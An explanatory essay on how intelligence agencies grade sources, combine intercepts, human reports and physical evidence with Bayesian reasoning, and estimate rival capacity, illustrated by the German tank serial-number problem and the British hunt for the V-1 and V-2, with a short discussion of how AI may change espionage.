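# Verifying an adversary's military or industrial capacity from intercepted communications and human reports

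## How intercepts, human reports and physical evidence are combined

Governments try to work out what rival states have built in secret, such as how many tanks a factory makes, whether a plant enriches uranium, or what goes on in a closed laboratory. Because rivals seldom help and often mislead, intelligence agencies combine intercepted communications, reports from people who have been inside, and physical traces such as buildings, serial numbers or particles in the air. Years later, captured records, inspections or participants' testimony sometimes show what was really there, and historians can check the estimates against them. Such evidence exists for a fair number of estimates made since 1939. It is also the best available guide to the newer problem of whether outsiders could establish where a state trains its AI systems and how much computing power it uses.

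An estimate of a rival's capacity has to establish whether a facility or force exists, where it is, how large it is and what it is used for. More often than one might expect, an agency can answer some of these questions but not others. It can hold good photographs of a building for years without knowing what its occupants do, or be sure that a weapons programme exists without knowing where to look for it. It is therefore useful to identify which of the four questions a report helps answer.

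### What each kind of source is good for

Signals intelligence is information from intercepted communications (radio, telephone, mail, network traffic) or from electronic emissions such as radar. Even when analysts cannot read a message, they can often learn where the transmitter is, which office reports to which, and how busy the link is. When they can read it, routine messages about deliveries, repairs and postings may reveal a good deal about the size of an organisation. But the other side can encrypt its messages, send them by courier, or stage them to mislead whoever is listening. Two people on the telephone also rarely explain what both already know, which usually includes the purpose of the place they work in.

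Human sources, who include agents, defectors, refugees, prisoners, employees and whistleblowers, can explain other evidence. Mulligan, a former case officer (an officer who recruits and runs agents), writes in *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, that only human sources may be able to supply foreign leaders' intentions and files on computers with no network connection. But people also lie, guess and say what they think the listener is paying for. Mulligan lists some reasons why agents invent reports: they have lost their access, fear dismissal, want more money or have changed sides. Honest sources also have limited knowledge. A welder knows the hall he worked in but may have only canteen gossip about the rest of the site. In *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on the logic of testimony in intelligence work, Aviezer Tucker shows that gossip loses value each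 time it is passed on. If one person preserves half of the original information and a second passes on nine-tenths of what he heard, the listener gets 0.5 × 0.9, or 45% of the original.

Imagery, meaning photographs and other pictures taken from aircraft or satellites, is good at showing where a site is and how big it is. Mulligan points out that anybody can now order commercial satellite pictures with a resolution of about 30 centimetres. Imagery is weaker at showing what a site is used for. Bruce (2020), in *The Rise and Fall of an Intelligence Discipline*, describes deep underground command posts that the Soviet Union dug from the late 1940s near Chekhov and Sharapovo, outside Moscow, where its leaders could sit out a nuclear war. The builders disguised the sites so that they looked like research and development facilities on American satellite pictures. A US Air Force group established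 their purpose only in the early 1980s, after comparing ten years of pictures for changes and oddities.

Analysts search other physical evidence for signatures, which are observable features, such as a rare material, a power load or a type of cooling equipment, that set one kind of facility apart from others. A signature is less useful when many unrelated facilities share it. For example, a heavy power line may lead to a weapons plant or to an aluminium smelter.

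Each kind of source fails in different ways, so analysts triangulate by testing a claim against at least two independent kinds of source. For example, a refugee names a town and says what the plant there makes, a photograph shows a new fence and a railway spur, and intercepted traffic links the site to a ministry, though none of these would be enough to establish the claim alone.

### Grades, probability words and confidence levels

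Before anyone can combine reports, someone has to mark how far to trust each one. The usual scheme goes back to the British Admiralty. According to Leiden Security and Global Affairs, a new Director of Naval Intelligence arrived there in 1939 to find reports coming in with no clear indication of their value, and thought this "intolerable". His division began to grade the source with a letter and the information with a numeral, from A1 to D5. NATO later used a longer version of this Admiralty system. Dragos reproduces the definitions from the NATO agreement of January 2003, here in shortened form:

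| Letter | Reliability of the source | Numeral | Credibility of the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable: right in the past, some doubt in this case | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable: used only occasionally | 3 | Possibly true: does not conflict with the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
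| E | Unreliable: unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier information |
| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged: nothing to compare it with |

Officers must grade the source and the information separately, so a probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2. Information gets a 1 only if it is certain to come from a different source than the information already on file. Without that certainty, the best mark it can get is 2, however many reports agree.

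The scheme has faults. The letter reflects a source's past record, and Tucker describes how an adversary can exploit this by sending an agency accurate but trivial information through one channel for years, then using that channel for a single major lie. The numerals 3 to 5 measure how well a report fits what the agency already believes, so surprising but true reports get worse grades. Graders are also cautious. Tucker cites a finding that most sources are graded B2, which sounds positive but commits the grader to little.

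Readers of the grades also use them poorly. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) tested 74 intelligence analysts and 175 people from outside the profession. Among other pairs, they compared A5 (improbable information from a completely reliable source) with E1 (confirmed information from an unreliable source), and found no clear difference in how accurate either group judged the two to be. There should be a difference under NATO's definitions, because an E1 report agrees with information that reached the agency by another route, and that agreement should usually count for more than the source's record.

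Grades apply to single reports. For finished judgements, American agencies follow Intelligence Community Directive 203, issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), as the directive is titled, ties words to ranges of probability:

| Term | Permitted alternative | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
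| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Words such as "possible" and "probable" used to be looser. A reader asked the National Security Agency, the American signals intelligence service, whether the two terms still stood for 20% and 80% confidence. The agency replied in a 2005 note, which appears in The Intercept's *Write Right* (2018), that reporters should use them in whatever way they felt able to defend.

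A confidence level, unlike a probability, is the agency's rating (low, moderate or high) of how well its sources and reasoning support the judgement. An analyst might put the chance that a plant exists at 60% on the basis of a dozen good reports or a single thin one. ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a probability word in the same sentence, because readers confuse them, but the directive does not define high, moderate or low. A National Intelligence University paper, released by ODNI in 2024 with information to April 2019, reports that most agencies agreed on the three levels but disagreed on the criteria. All put the quality of sources first, and some also weighed the number of assumptions, the difficulty of the question or the potential for deception. "High confidence" therefore does not mean quite the same thing at every agency. The paper also reports that most products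 seemed to default to "moderate".

### Two reports, or one report twice

None of these labels shows how much two reports together should move an estimate. For that there is Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability when new evidence comes in. A convenient version is the one given by Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, who as a CIA analyst took part in the agency's trials of the method:

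R = P × L

P is the odds in favour of a claim before the new evidence, and R is the odds after it. L is the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. In Zlotnick's example, foreign troops move up to a border. If analysts think this move is twice as likely when war is coming as when it is not, L is 2. Evidence that is equally likely either way, however dramatic it looks, has an L of 1 and leaves the odds unchanged.

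In an invented example, an agency thinks there is a 10% chance, or odds of 1 to 9, that a missile plant is hidden in a certain valley. It then intercepts calls about guarded freight going into the valley, and its analysts judge such calls four times as likely if the plant exists as if it doesn't. The odds become 4 to 9, and the probability becomes 4/13, or about 31%. A person then reports seeing missile casings there, and the analysts judge such a report three times as likely if the plant exists. The odds rise to 12 to 9, and the probability rises to 12/21, or about 57%.

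If the man saw nothing himself and got the story from an officer in a friendly service who had read a summary of the intercept, his report adds no evidence. Given the intercept, his report would be equally likely whether or not there is a plant, so its ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 31%. In ODNI's vocabulary, the plant is "likely" if the second report is independent and "unlikely" if it only repeats the intercept. If the man had heard the rumour but also noticed something himself, the analysts might give his report a ratio of 1.5, which would raise the probability to 40%.

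Analysts use the term "circular reporting" when several reports look independent but go back to one origin. Tucker defines sources as independent if no information has passed between them. Zlotnick defines independence statistically. If the claim is assumed true, receiving the first report must not change the chance of receiving the second, and the same must hold if the claim is assumed false. Tucker's definition allows one witness to prompt another. If a prisoner agrees to talk because he hears that his comrade has talked, the two accounts remain independent as long as he does not learn what the comrade said.

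Agreement between independent sources can be very strong evidence, even when the sources are poor. Tucker imagines two people who each say they cannot remember a seven-digit code and are only guessing. If both give the same number, and neither got it from the other or from a familiar telephone number, the chance of coincidence is one in ten million. Agreement on a yes-or-no question is much weaker evidence, since seven people tossing coins will all answer "yes" about once in 128 tries. This is why interrogators press for detail. Detail from only one person proves little, though a vivid story can be very persuasive, as American and German services learned from the Iraqi defector code-named Curveball.

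To find out whether reports are independent, analysts have to trace each one back through every link and look for points where the sources could have been in contact. Tucker suggests using travel and telephone records to check whether sources met. He also warns against the lone source who claims to speak for a whole network, like the vacuum-cleaner salesman in Graham Greene's novel *Our Man in Havana*, whose sub-agents do not exist. Sources who never met may also tell the same false story because they want the same thing. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, Maronite Christian sources assured Israeli intelligence that the population would greet Israeli troops as liberators. They had an interest in bringing Israel in and would have said this whether or not it was true. Each such report has a likelihood ratio close to 1, so even ten of them together are weak evidence.

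Zlotnick acknowledged that the arithmetic has weaknesses. The ratios of 4 and 3 are judgements, and analysts will differ over them. Worse, an analyst who finds a claim hard to believe tends to mark down every report in its favour, so his doubt counts twice, once in P and again in L. Evidence also loses value with time, so a report that was good evidence in January of what a government was doing is weaker evidence of what it is doing in February. The result also depends heavily on the prior. With a prior of 1%, the same two independent reports yield only about 11%, which is one reason why searching a whole country is so much harder than checking one suspected valley.

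What the reports agree on also matters, because they can confirm that a state has certain equipment without confirming what it is for. Tucker gives the example of two well-placed agents, unknown to each other, who both report that a state has bought aluminium tubes suitable for either rockets or uranium centrifuges. Their agreement makes the purchase nearly certain but leaves its purpose open.

### Deception, and what silence is worth

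All this assumes that rivals only withhold information, but often they also deceive. Bruce, who worked on the problem inside the American agencies, separates denial from deception. Denial means blocking collection, for example by encrypting a link or putting a roof over a test stand. Deception means feeding false, misleading or selectively true information into channels the other side watches. A deceiver tries to make evidence for a claim as likely to appear when the claim is false as when it is true. In the worked example, this would push the true likelihood ratio towards 1 while the analyst still believed it was 4. The deceiver may use several channels at once. If a double agent and a staged radio message confirm each other, they count as one source because the rival's deception staff is behind both.

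Heuer (1981), in *Strategic Deception and Counterdeception*, drew on experimental psychology and wartime history to argue that it is far easier to reinforce a target's beliefs than to change them, and that deceptions designed to reinforce existing beliefs seldom fail. During the Second World War, for example, the British tried to expose one of the German agents they had turned, so that Berlin would trust the others more. The Germans went on believing in him however blatantly he behaved.

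Guarding against deception can also do harm. Heuer warned that people remember famous deceptions and forget the many operations that involved none, so they come to suspect it everywhere. This happened at the CIA under James Angleton, chief of counterintelligence until 1974. Bruce describes how suspicion of an all-embracing Soviet "master plot" clouded the case of a defector, Yuri Nosenko, for a decade and left many officers hostile to the whole subject of deception. If analysts dismiss all contrary evidence as planted, nothing can disprove their theory, so it is useless for making estimates.

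An absence of reports should be weighed like any other evidence, but it is evidence only where reports would be expected. Suppose that an agency covers a region so well that a plant there would produce a report four times in five, while a false alarm would turn up one time in twenty if there were no plant. Hearing nothing then has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.95, about 0.21, and a 10% suspicion drops to a little over 2%. If coverage is poor and a real plant would produce a report only one time in ten, with the same false-alarm rate, the ratio is 0.90/0.95 and the suspicion drops only to 9.5%. Tucker argues that rocket and nuclear programmes need buildings and skilled people and so ought to produce signs, and that whether imagery picks up those signs should shift the estimate either way. A state that practises denial wants its rival to have poor coverage but believe it is good, so that the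 rival treats silence as strong evidence that there is no plant.

### Knowing something and proving it to others

The estimates discussed so far were for the government that collected the evidence. Its officials can ask who the source is, read the intercept and question the analyst. An estimate used for a treaty or an international dispute has to meet further requirements. Bruce recounts that American intelligence began monitoring Soviet compliance with arms control agreements in the 1970s. Diplomats use the term "national technical means" for the satellites, sensors and intercepts of its own that a state uses to check another state without that state's cooperation.

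A government can satisfy itself by monitoring, but to verify a claim to others it must convince people who may never see the sources. Publishing an intercept would show the rival which communications link to change, and naming an agent would endanger his life. Allies, inspectors and the public then have only the government's word, which they must weigh as testimony from an interested party. They have to consider whether the government would make the same accusation if it were wrong or lying. Suppose they initially put the chance that the accusation is true at 10%, and think the government is twice as likely to make it if it is true as if it is false. Hearing the accusation raises their estimate to 18%, even if the government, with the full file, has good reason to be 95% confident.

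The value of evidence depends separately on how much an agency learns from it and how much of it the agency can show to others. A report from an agent inside the programme may be very informative but almost impossible to share. A commercial satellite picture that anybody can buy, or a soil sample that several laboratories can test, may be less informative but more persuasive to a sceptical foreign ministry. In practice, agencies often use secret sources to learn where to look, then look there for evidence they can show.

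### Does AI make human sources more important?

Mulligan's March 2026 article considers how AI may change the balance between these sources. The views are his own, not the CIA's, and he presents them as an argument about what agencies should do rather than a finding about what they are doing. He expects human sources to become more important, for reasons he considers largely independent of each other.

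One reason is that AI will make technical collection easy and widely available, as has already happened with satellite pictures, so a state will find it harder to get ahead of its rivals that way. Mulligan compares this with betting on horses. In the 1980s gamblers with data and statistical models made fortunes, but now every serious bettor has the models, and the advantage has returned to people who can see that a horse is unwell. Another reason is disinformation. Suppose, he writes, that a country uses AI to add ten fake telephone calls, indistinguishable from real ones, for every real call of intelligence value. An eavesdropper would have the words but couldn't tell which calls were real, while an agent might know which were real without knowing what anyone said. Their combined information would show what was said in the real calls. Finally, if AI weakens encryption or makes any electronic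 message suspect, face-to-face meetings and hidden packages will again become valuable ways for spies to communicate.

Arithmetic supports the example of the fake calls. Suppose a genuine call mentions the missile plant 40% of the time if the plant exists and 10% if it does not, which gives the ratio of 4 used earlier. Now suppose there are ten fakes for each genuine call, and 10% of the fakes mention the plant whether or not it exists. The ratio for a call picked at random falls to about 1.3, so a mention raises a 10% probability that the plant exists to only 12%, instead of 31%. If an agent can tell which calls are genuine, the ratio for those calls is again 4.

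The wider conclusion is less well supported. Mulligan's argument from cheapness is about gaining an advantage over rivals, but a government can benefit from knowing whether a plant exists even if its rivals can find out too. His argument from disinformation applies much better to communications than to physical evidence, because forging a telephone call does not create a concrete structure or draw power from a grid. A state can still disguise a building, however, and decades ago Heuer listed the spoofing of technical sensors among the standard channels of deception.

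AI also helps human sources who lie, as Mulligan explains. An agent can run a language model on his own computer, give it his past reports and his colleagues' names, and have it invent plausible secrets, with forged documents and photographs to match. Until now, that sort of support generally took an intelligence service. Meeting the agent in person proves who delivered the report, but not that its contents are true. If fabrication becomes this easy, the ratio of 3 for the man who saw the casings must also come down, and physical corroboration becomes more valuable for his report, as it does for the intercept.

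Mulligan also doubts that most case officers would see the importance of a mention of extreme ultraviolet lithography, a technique for making advanced chips, and an officer who does not recognise a secret will not report it. He wants all case officers to have basic training in AI, and he thinks recruitment could go well because many people who work on AI are uneasy about it. But the most important agent in his example, the one who knows which calls are real, has to work close to the office that makes the fakes. Mulligan's discussion of cameras, tiny drones and automatic face recognition gives good reasons to think that such a person will be harder to meet.

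## German tank production, 1940 to 1945: agents' reports against serial numbers

During the Second World War, the Allies first estimated German tank production from agents, prisoners and calculations based on pre-war capacity. In 1943 a small group of American analysts in London began to work from the serial numbers on captured equipment. After the war the Allies obtained the production statistics of Albert Speer's armaments ministry, and Ruggles and Brodie (1947), in *An Empirical Approach to Economic Intelligence in World War II*, compared both sets of estimates with them. Ruggles was judging his own work, since he had worked out how to estimate tank output from serial numbers, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Nancy and Richard Ruggles* (2021). But he and Brodie used German figures as the test and also reported the method's failures.

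### Why the early estimates were too high

Before 1943 analysts had two main ways of calculating total output. They could scale up Germany's pre-war production in line with British or American experience, or they could list the units they believed the German army had and multiply by the equipment each was supposed to hold. Both methods needed so many assumptions that they could produce almost any answer. A British Cabinet record in the History Commons collection contains a proposal to combine them. The service departments would estimate how large Germany's forces might become, and the Ministry of Economic Warfare would work out whether German industry could maintain them. Such a check can rule out a force too large for industry to maintain, but it can't show whether the tanks for a smaller force have been built.

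Ruggles and Brodie recall that secret sources and interrogations produced masses of contradictory reports, in which an analyst could find support for any output figure at any plant. Some were probably accurate, but nobody could tell which. History News Network's *How Allied Forces Used Tank Serial Numbers To Defeat The Germans* also lists decoded transmissions among the early sources. Ruggles and Brodie do not mention them, so it is unclear whether intercepts contributed much to the estimates.

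Contradictory reports would explain why the estimates were unreliable, but not why they were too high. The analysts had to fall back on whatever figure seemed reasonable, and after Germany's quick victories in Poland and France, that was a very large one. Ruggles and Brodie blame a "myth of German invincibility" that Nazi propagandists had built on those victories. Allied agencies also overestimated output in other industries. They thought Germany made between 900,000 and 1.2 million tyres a month, when the average for 1943 was about 186,000. They put truck production at around 200,000 a year, against an official figure of about 80,000 for 1942, though that figure may cover only military trucks. A few bad agents are unlikely to have caused overestimates across such different industries.

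### Working out the numbering systems

The new method began with tyres. British experts had recorded the markings on about 2,000 of them, taken from aircraft shot down over Britain and from supply dumps in North Africa, mainly to identify the makers. They lacked the staff to go further, so they let the Economic Warfare Division of the American embassy use the collection. Each tyre had its maker's name, a serial number and two letters for the date of manufacture. The letters were meant to hide a tyre's age from customers, but they were not hard to decipher. One letter varied far more than the other, so it had to stand for the month. Fulda used the letters of FULDA MUNSTER for January to December, and Dunlop spelled "Dunlop Arbeit" backwards.

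Continental, the largest maker, was more difficult. Its month letters could spell Braunschweig, where it had its central offices, but reading them in that order split the serial numbers into scattered monthly batches. With more tyres, the analysts found that the gaps between months varied no more than the gaps within them. Continental had therefore numbered its tyres in one continuous series, and its month code used the letters of Braunschweig in a different order. Once the analysts could date the numbers, they could see how far each maker's series had advanced in a month.

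The analysts had about 1,200 tank chassis numbers, most of them from captured papers such as log books, unit inventories and repair records. Each type of tank had its own series, which a central authority had divided into bands for the different manufacturers. Each new model also started at a fresh block of 100, so the numbers at the top of a block often went unused. To estimate how many were unused, the analysts looked at the last two digits of each chassis number. If the Germans had filled every block, about a quarter of the sample should have fallen in each quarter of the block. For the Mark II tank, 42% fell in the lowest quarter and only 10% in the highest. If the lowest quarter was always full, only about 60 of every 100 numbers belonged to a real tank. An analyst who ignored the gaps would then have overestimated Mark II production by about two-thirds.

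Gearbox serial numbers were much easier to analyze, because each type of tank used only one or two unbroken series. After allowing for spare gearboxes, the analysts could update an estimate from one or two new tanks. By January 1945 they knew how many Mark V (Panther) tanks Germany had made in November 1944.

### From the highest number to the total

Suppose that a country numbers its tanks from 1 to an unknown total N, and its enemy captures k of them at random. The highest serial number among them is m. There must be at least m tanks, but the enemy is unlikely to have captured the last one made, so m alone is usually too low. The standard estimate is:

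N = m + m/k − 1

*The German Tank Problem & Navigating by Scent* (France, 2026) derives the same formula from the average gap between captured serial numbers, and applies it to robots that track smells. The m − k uncaptured numbers below m lie in k gaps, counting the stretch below the lowest captured number, so the average gap is (m − k)/k, or m/k − 1. If capture is random, the unseen stretch above m should on average be as long as any other gap, so the formula adds one average gap to m.

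For example, if the enemy captures tanks numbered 8, 21, 33, 47 and 60, the gaps before them contain 7, 12, 11, 13 and 12 unseen numbers, an average of 11. Adding this average to the highest number gives an estimate of 60 + 11 = 71 tanks.

Five captured tanks still leave plenty of doubt about the total. If there were 108 tanks, the chance that five random captures would all be numbered 60 or lower would be slightly under 5%, so a total of 100 is quite possible, but 400 is not. The five numbers are about 6,400 times as probable if there are 71 tanks as if there are 400. An analyst whose agents had convinced him that 400 was a hundred times as likely as 71 would still have to conclude that 71 was more likely, as long as he accepted that the captures were random. *A Bayesian treatment of the German tank problem* (Simon, 2023) applies Bayes' theorem in this way to every possible total at once,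 with starting probabilities that can come from other intelligence.

Simpler rules do worse than the gap formula. Scientific American's *How math helped the Allies win World War II* gives an example with 271 tanks, of which the enemy has captured 15, the highest numbered 242. Doubling the middle serial number gives an estimate of 231 and doubling the average gives 237, both impossible because tank 242 exists. The gap formula gives 257.

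Ruggles and Brodie describe the same reasoning at work on the Panther, though they do not print the formula, which the statistician Leo Goodman published in 1952. Shortly before the Normandy landings of June 1944, army intelligence heard rumours that Germany was making Panthers in large numbers. The analysts in London had only two to examine, one captured in Sicily and one captured by the Soviet army. Both ran on rubber-tyred wheels, and each tyre was marked with the number of the mould that had formed it. On the Soviet-captured tank, the numbers ran from 1 to 9 and each appeared at least three times, so the plant evidently had nine moulds. On the tank from Sicily, one maker had supplied about 20 tyres, and the highest mould number was 77. Adding the average gap between mould numbers, about 3, gave an estimate of about 80 moulds. With 88 moulds, the highest of 20 random numbers would have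 been 77 or lower only about one time in 14.

British wheel makers told the analysts how many wheels such moulds could produce. After allowing for spares, the analysts estimated that Germany was making 270 Panthers a month by February 1944. They got a similar answer by comparing mould numbers with tank output for other German types. Both calculations started from the same count of Panther moulds, so they were not independent, but the estimate was close to the 276 that German records show for that month. The rumours had also been right, but the analysts could not have got a number from them.

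### How close the estimates came

Ruggles and Brodie compare monthly tank production as follows:

| Month | Speer ministry's figure | Estimate from serial numbers | Estimate by American and British agencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | 122 | 169 | 1,000 |
| June 1941 | 271 | 244 | 1,550 |
| August 1942 | 342 | 327 | 1,550 |

The agencies' figures were four and a half to eight times actual production. The serial-number estimate was 39% too high for June 1940, when production was small, but only 10% and 4% too low for the later months. When the first serial-number report on tanks appeared, the accepted estimate of Germany's total tank production was about 40,000. The report put the total at no more than 14,000.

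The comparison is a little unfair to the agencies. Their figures come from a document of 10 August 1942, while the serial-number analysts began work in 1943 and estimated past production with far more captured material. But the Panther estimates show that the method could also work within a month or two of production.

Markings could also explain why honest human reports were misleading. At one stage, prisoners and reports from the ground suggested that the Germans were running out of ammunition, which would have made the ammunition plants tempting bombing targets. Each round carried its exact date of assembly, and for most types the captured rounds were old enough to show that Germany had ample stocks. The shortages were real but local, caused by local transport breakdowns. The Allies decided not to target the ammunition industry.

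### What breaks the method

The formula assumes that the numbers run consecutively from 1 and that every item is equally likely to be captured, but neither is certain in war. Simon points out that bias in what gets captured adds uncertainty that the formula leaves out. Aircraft tyres, for example, made up about 15% of German production but almost 60% of the tyre sample, because so much of the sample came from aircraft shot down over England. The analysts therefore treated aircraft and truck tyres separately.

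The analysts failed to correct the problem for assault guns (guns mounted on tank chassis). Allied teams in the field neglected these vehicles in favour of tanks, and one collector was known as "Panther-happy". The analysts therefore had no serial numbers for many types, and underestimated production by 71% in 1942 and 62% in 1943. Estimates based on the guns themselves showed the true level, but the analysts did not adopt them.

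Clark, Gonye and Miller (2021), in *Lessons from the German Tank Problem*, worked out an estimator for series whose first number is unknown. It uses the spread between the lowest and highest captured numbers, and its variance is at least twice that of the ordinary formula.

Production is harder to estimate when several factories use separate series of serial numbers. *The German Tank Problem with Multiple Factories* (Miller, Sharma and Yang, 2024) gives a small example in which an enemy has two factories of equal size and the captured tanks are numbered 5, 22, 114 and 124. If all four came from the first factory, it made about 150 tanks and the total is about 300. But if there is a break of 75 unused numbers between the two factories' series, each factory probably made about 30 tanks and the total is only about 60. The paper suggests splitting the sample at its widest gaps and estimating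 each factory's production separately.

This works only if the sample includes a tank from every factory. With five equal factories, the chance that at least one is missing is 48% with ten captured tanks and below 1% with 30. In simulations with five factories, Miller and colleagues found that their estimator performed very badly with ten tanks but improved greatly with a few more. They conclude that a country can help to hide its output by leaving large gaps between its factories' numbers, although an enemy with enough captured tanks can still find the gaps. Numbers drawn at random from a very large range would be a better defence, but they would make spare parts harder to manage.

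German missiles exposed two further weaknesses in the serial-number method. For the V-1 flying bomb, the analysts had to count components because the numbering of finished bombs was too complicated. They estimated that Germany made 18,000 bombs in June and July 1944, but a shortage of sheet metal had delayed assembly, and the true figure was probably no more than 6,000. A count of AI chips has the same limitation, since manufactured chips may not yet be running in a data centre. For the V-2 rocket, the first estimate was 670 against a true total of 1,900, because Germany had numbered its experimental rockets in a different series and never fired them at England or Belgium. The next four estimates were within 17% of the true figures, and two were exactly right, although the fullest study used only 25 rockets. Serial numbers in intercepted messages about rocket consignments can be used in the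 same way as numbers on wreckage.

### How many, but not where

Analysts can use serial numbers to answer one of the four questions about a rival's capacity, the question of scale. A captured tank already shows that such tanks exist and what they are for, but its serial number doesn't show where the factory is. For the V-2, analysts could count the rockets almost perfectly and concluded that a single plant assembled them, but they could not identify the plant.

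Other markings sometimes helped the analysts locate manufacturers. After 1940 the German authorities replaced the names of tank makers with three-letter codes, but they left the serial numbers and the inspectors' stamps unchanged. Krupp's plant at Magdeburg filed its name off the old nameplates and stamped the code in its place. On an experimental V-2 that fell in Sweden, the analysts found an inspector's stamp, number 109, on the opening for the jet. Their files showed the same stamp on heavy shells, and they traced the maker's code on those shells, through other ammunition, to the firm of Polte in Magdeburg. They confirmed after the war that Polte had made the part. They could trace it only because they had examined large quantities of the firm's earlier products. Neither this method nor counting serial numbers works for a secret plant whose products never leave the country.

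## German rockets and flying bombs, 1939 to 1944

British officials argued for well over a year about whether the V-2 rocket existed and how big it was before Allied analysts could count the rockets from fragments that fell on England. Germany was developing two long-range weapons at the same site. The flying bomb, later known as the V-1, was a small pilotless jet aircraft that took off from a ramp. The V-2, which its designers called the A-4, was a rocket that climbed more than fifty miles and came down too fast for guns or fighters to stop. The British did not realise at first that these were separate weapons, so some honest reports about one looked like bad reports about the other.

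Much of the usual account comes from R. V. Jones, the physicist who ran scientific intelligence at the Air Ministry. He gave an early version in a lecture that the CIA reprinted as *Scientific Intelligence* (1947). Goodchild (2013), in *R. V. Jones and the Birth of Scientific Intelligence*, warns that historians have relied almost entirely on Jones's memories, and compares those memories with wartime papers. This caution matters most for the rocket's weight, which Jones got wrong for longer than his lecture suggests.

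### From the Oslo Report to the captured generals

Soon after war broke out in 1939, the British naval attaché in Oslo received an anonymous letter offering a report on German technical developments. The British could accept by opening their German-language news broadcast on a certain evening with the words "Hullo, hier ist London". They did so, and the document now known as the Oslo Report arrived early in November. Its author, Hans Ferdinand Mayer, a physicist at the electrical firm Siemens, wrote that Germany had two kinds of radar and was working on glider bombs and large rockets. He also named an experimental station at Peenemünde, on the Baltic coast.

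According to *The Threat From Long-Range Weapons*, a chapter of the British official history, the report covered so much that people suspected a hoax, arguing that one man could not know all this unless somebody had briefed him. But its many separate claims also made it easy to check. The British found both kinds of radar, and in 1943 the Germans began attacking ships with a glider bomb like the one Mayer had described. A working radar would also have been a valuable secret to give away merely to win British trust.

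For the next three years British intelligence heard almost nothing more about rockets. The lack of reports was weak evidence that Germany had none, because British intelligence had more urgent problems and was hardly looking. Late in 1942 an agent with no track record sent the first of three reports about rocket trials near Swinemünde, a port close to Peenemünde. Early in 1943 other informants placed the trials at Peenemünde itself. They reported ranges of up to 130 miles and warheads of five or ten tons.

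On 22 March 1943, according to the website Back to Normandy, the British also overheard two captured German generals discussing long-range missiles in a bugged room in London. Later accounts usually identify them as Wilhelm von Thoma and Ludwig Crüwell. Some writers doubt Thoma's part and suspect it was invented to protect agents in the Belgian and Luxembourg resistance. The official history does not name him, but it mentions a high-ranking prisoner who was "unwittingly indiscreet".

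A bugged conversation avoids some of the usual problems with human sources. A prisoner who thinks he is alone with a colleague has no reason to please or mislead an interrogator. He can still be mistaken, and he knows nothing about progress since his capture.

### Was the rocket a hoax?

The War Office and the Air Ministry disagreed about what to do with these reports. Jones wanted to collect more facts before raising an alarm. The War Office thought the danger too serious to keep among intelligence officers, and in April 1943 it warned the Chiefs of Staff. They arranged for Duncan Sandys, a junior minister at the Ministry of Supply, to lead an investigation. Jones later complained that the War Office had "barked too soon", but Sandys did not need an exact description of the rocket for his first task, which was to find out whether it existed and, if it did, to get defences started.

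Reconnaissance photographs of Peenemünde from the spring of 1942 showed heavy construction work, but when interpreters re-examined them in April 1943, along with three later sets, they found no decisive sign of rockets. In June, new photographs showed objects about 38 feet long and 7 feet across, lying in the open. On 26 June, Jones's section summarised the evidence from agents, prisoners and photographs. It concluded that the Germans were developing a long-range rocket at Peenemünde and that the evidence had not been planted, according to The National Archives' *An extract from Air Scientific Intelligence Interim Report on German Long-range Rockets* (1943).

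Lord Cherwell, Winston Churchill's scientific adviser, disagreed when ministers met three days later. Sandys was now describing a rocket of 60 to 100 tons, and Cherwell found it hard to believe that the Germans would spend so much effort on such an unwieldy weapon, or that they could make it work. He suspected that the rocket was a cover story for a real weapon, possibly a flying bomb. The objects at Peenemünde lay uncovered, where aircraft could photograph them, and he thought this supported his suspicion.

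Sandys replied that a successful hoax would probably lead the British to bomb Peenemünde, and that the Germans would hardly invite an attack on a valuable station. This argument depended on Peenemünde being valuable. Jones found evidence of its value in a circular about petrol coupons that a clerk in the German Air Ministry had sent to the air force's experimental stations. The clerk had apparently listed the stations in order of importance, and Peenemünde came above several that the British already knew to be important. Anyone planning a rocket hoax was unlikely to have thought of altering the address list on a petrol circular. The circular contained nothing about rockets, but it made Cherwell's explanation much less likely.

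The ministers decided to bomb Peenemünde. On the night of 17 August 1943, 597 aircraft set out and 40 failed to return. The raid killed 735 people, most of them foreign forced labourers. The British had placed agents among the foreign workers at the site. Jones claimed that the bombing also destroyed the production drawings and delayed the rocket by several months. The Germans abandoned their plan to assemble rockets at Peenemünde and two other factories, and moved the work to an underground plant in the Harz mountains. They also moved most of the test launches to Blizna, in occupied Poland, so the British had to find out again where the rockets were being assembled and tested.

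### Reading the flying bomb's test results

Jones had meanwhile begun what he called in a lecture "a very long shot". He reasoned that anyone testing a missile over the Baltic would need radar operators along the coast to track it and record where it fell. The German air force would probably use its best operators, and Jones knew who they were from earlier work on German radar. According to the website Weapons and Warfare, they belonged to the 14th and 15th Companies of the Air Signals Experimental Regiment. British listening stations and Hut 3, a section of the code-breaking centre at Bletchley Park, kept a special watch for any movement by these companies.

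In October 1943 the British found radar detachments of the regiment plotting the trial flights of a new missile. The operators sent their plots to Peenemünde in a home-made code so simple that the British could read it on sight.

The plots gave the missile's position at successive times, so the British could work out how the flying bomb performed. In a hypothetical example, a missile plotted 60 miles from its ramp, and at 120 miles ten minutes later, is flying at 360 miles an hour. The last plot before it falls shows its range. If several missiles have the same aiming point, the scatter of their final plots shows whether they are accurate enough to hit a dockyard or only a large city.

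The British were thus reading results that the Germans had collected for their own engineers, who needed them to be correct. Although such a weak code might have suggested that the messages were planted, this was less likely than if they had turned up unprompted, because Jones had picked out these companies himself before there was any missile traffic to attract his attention.

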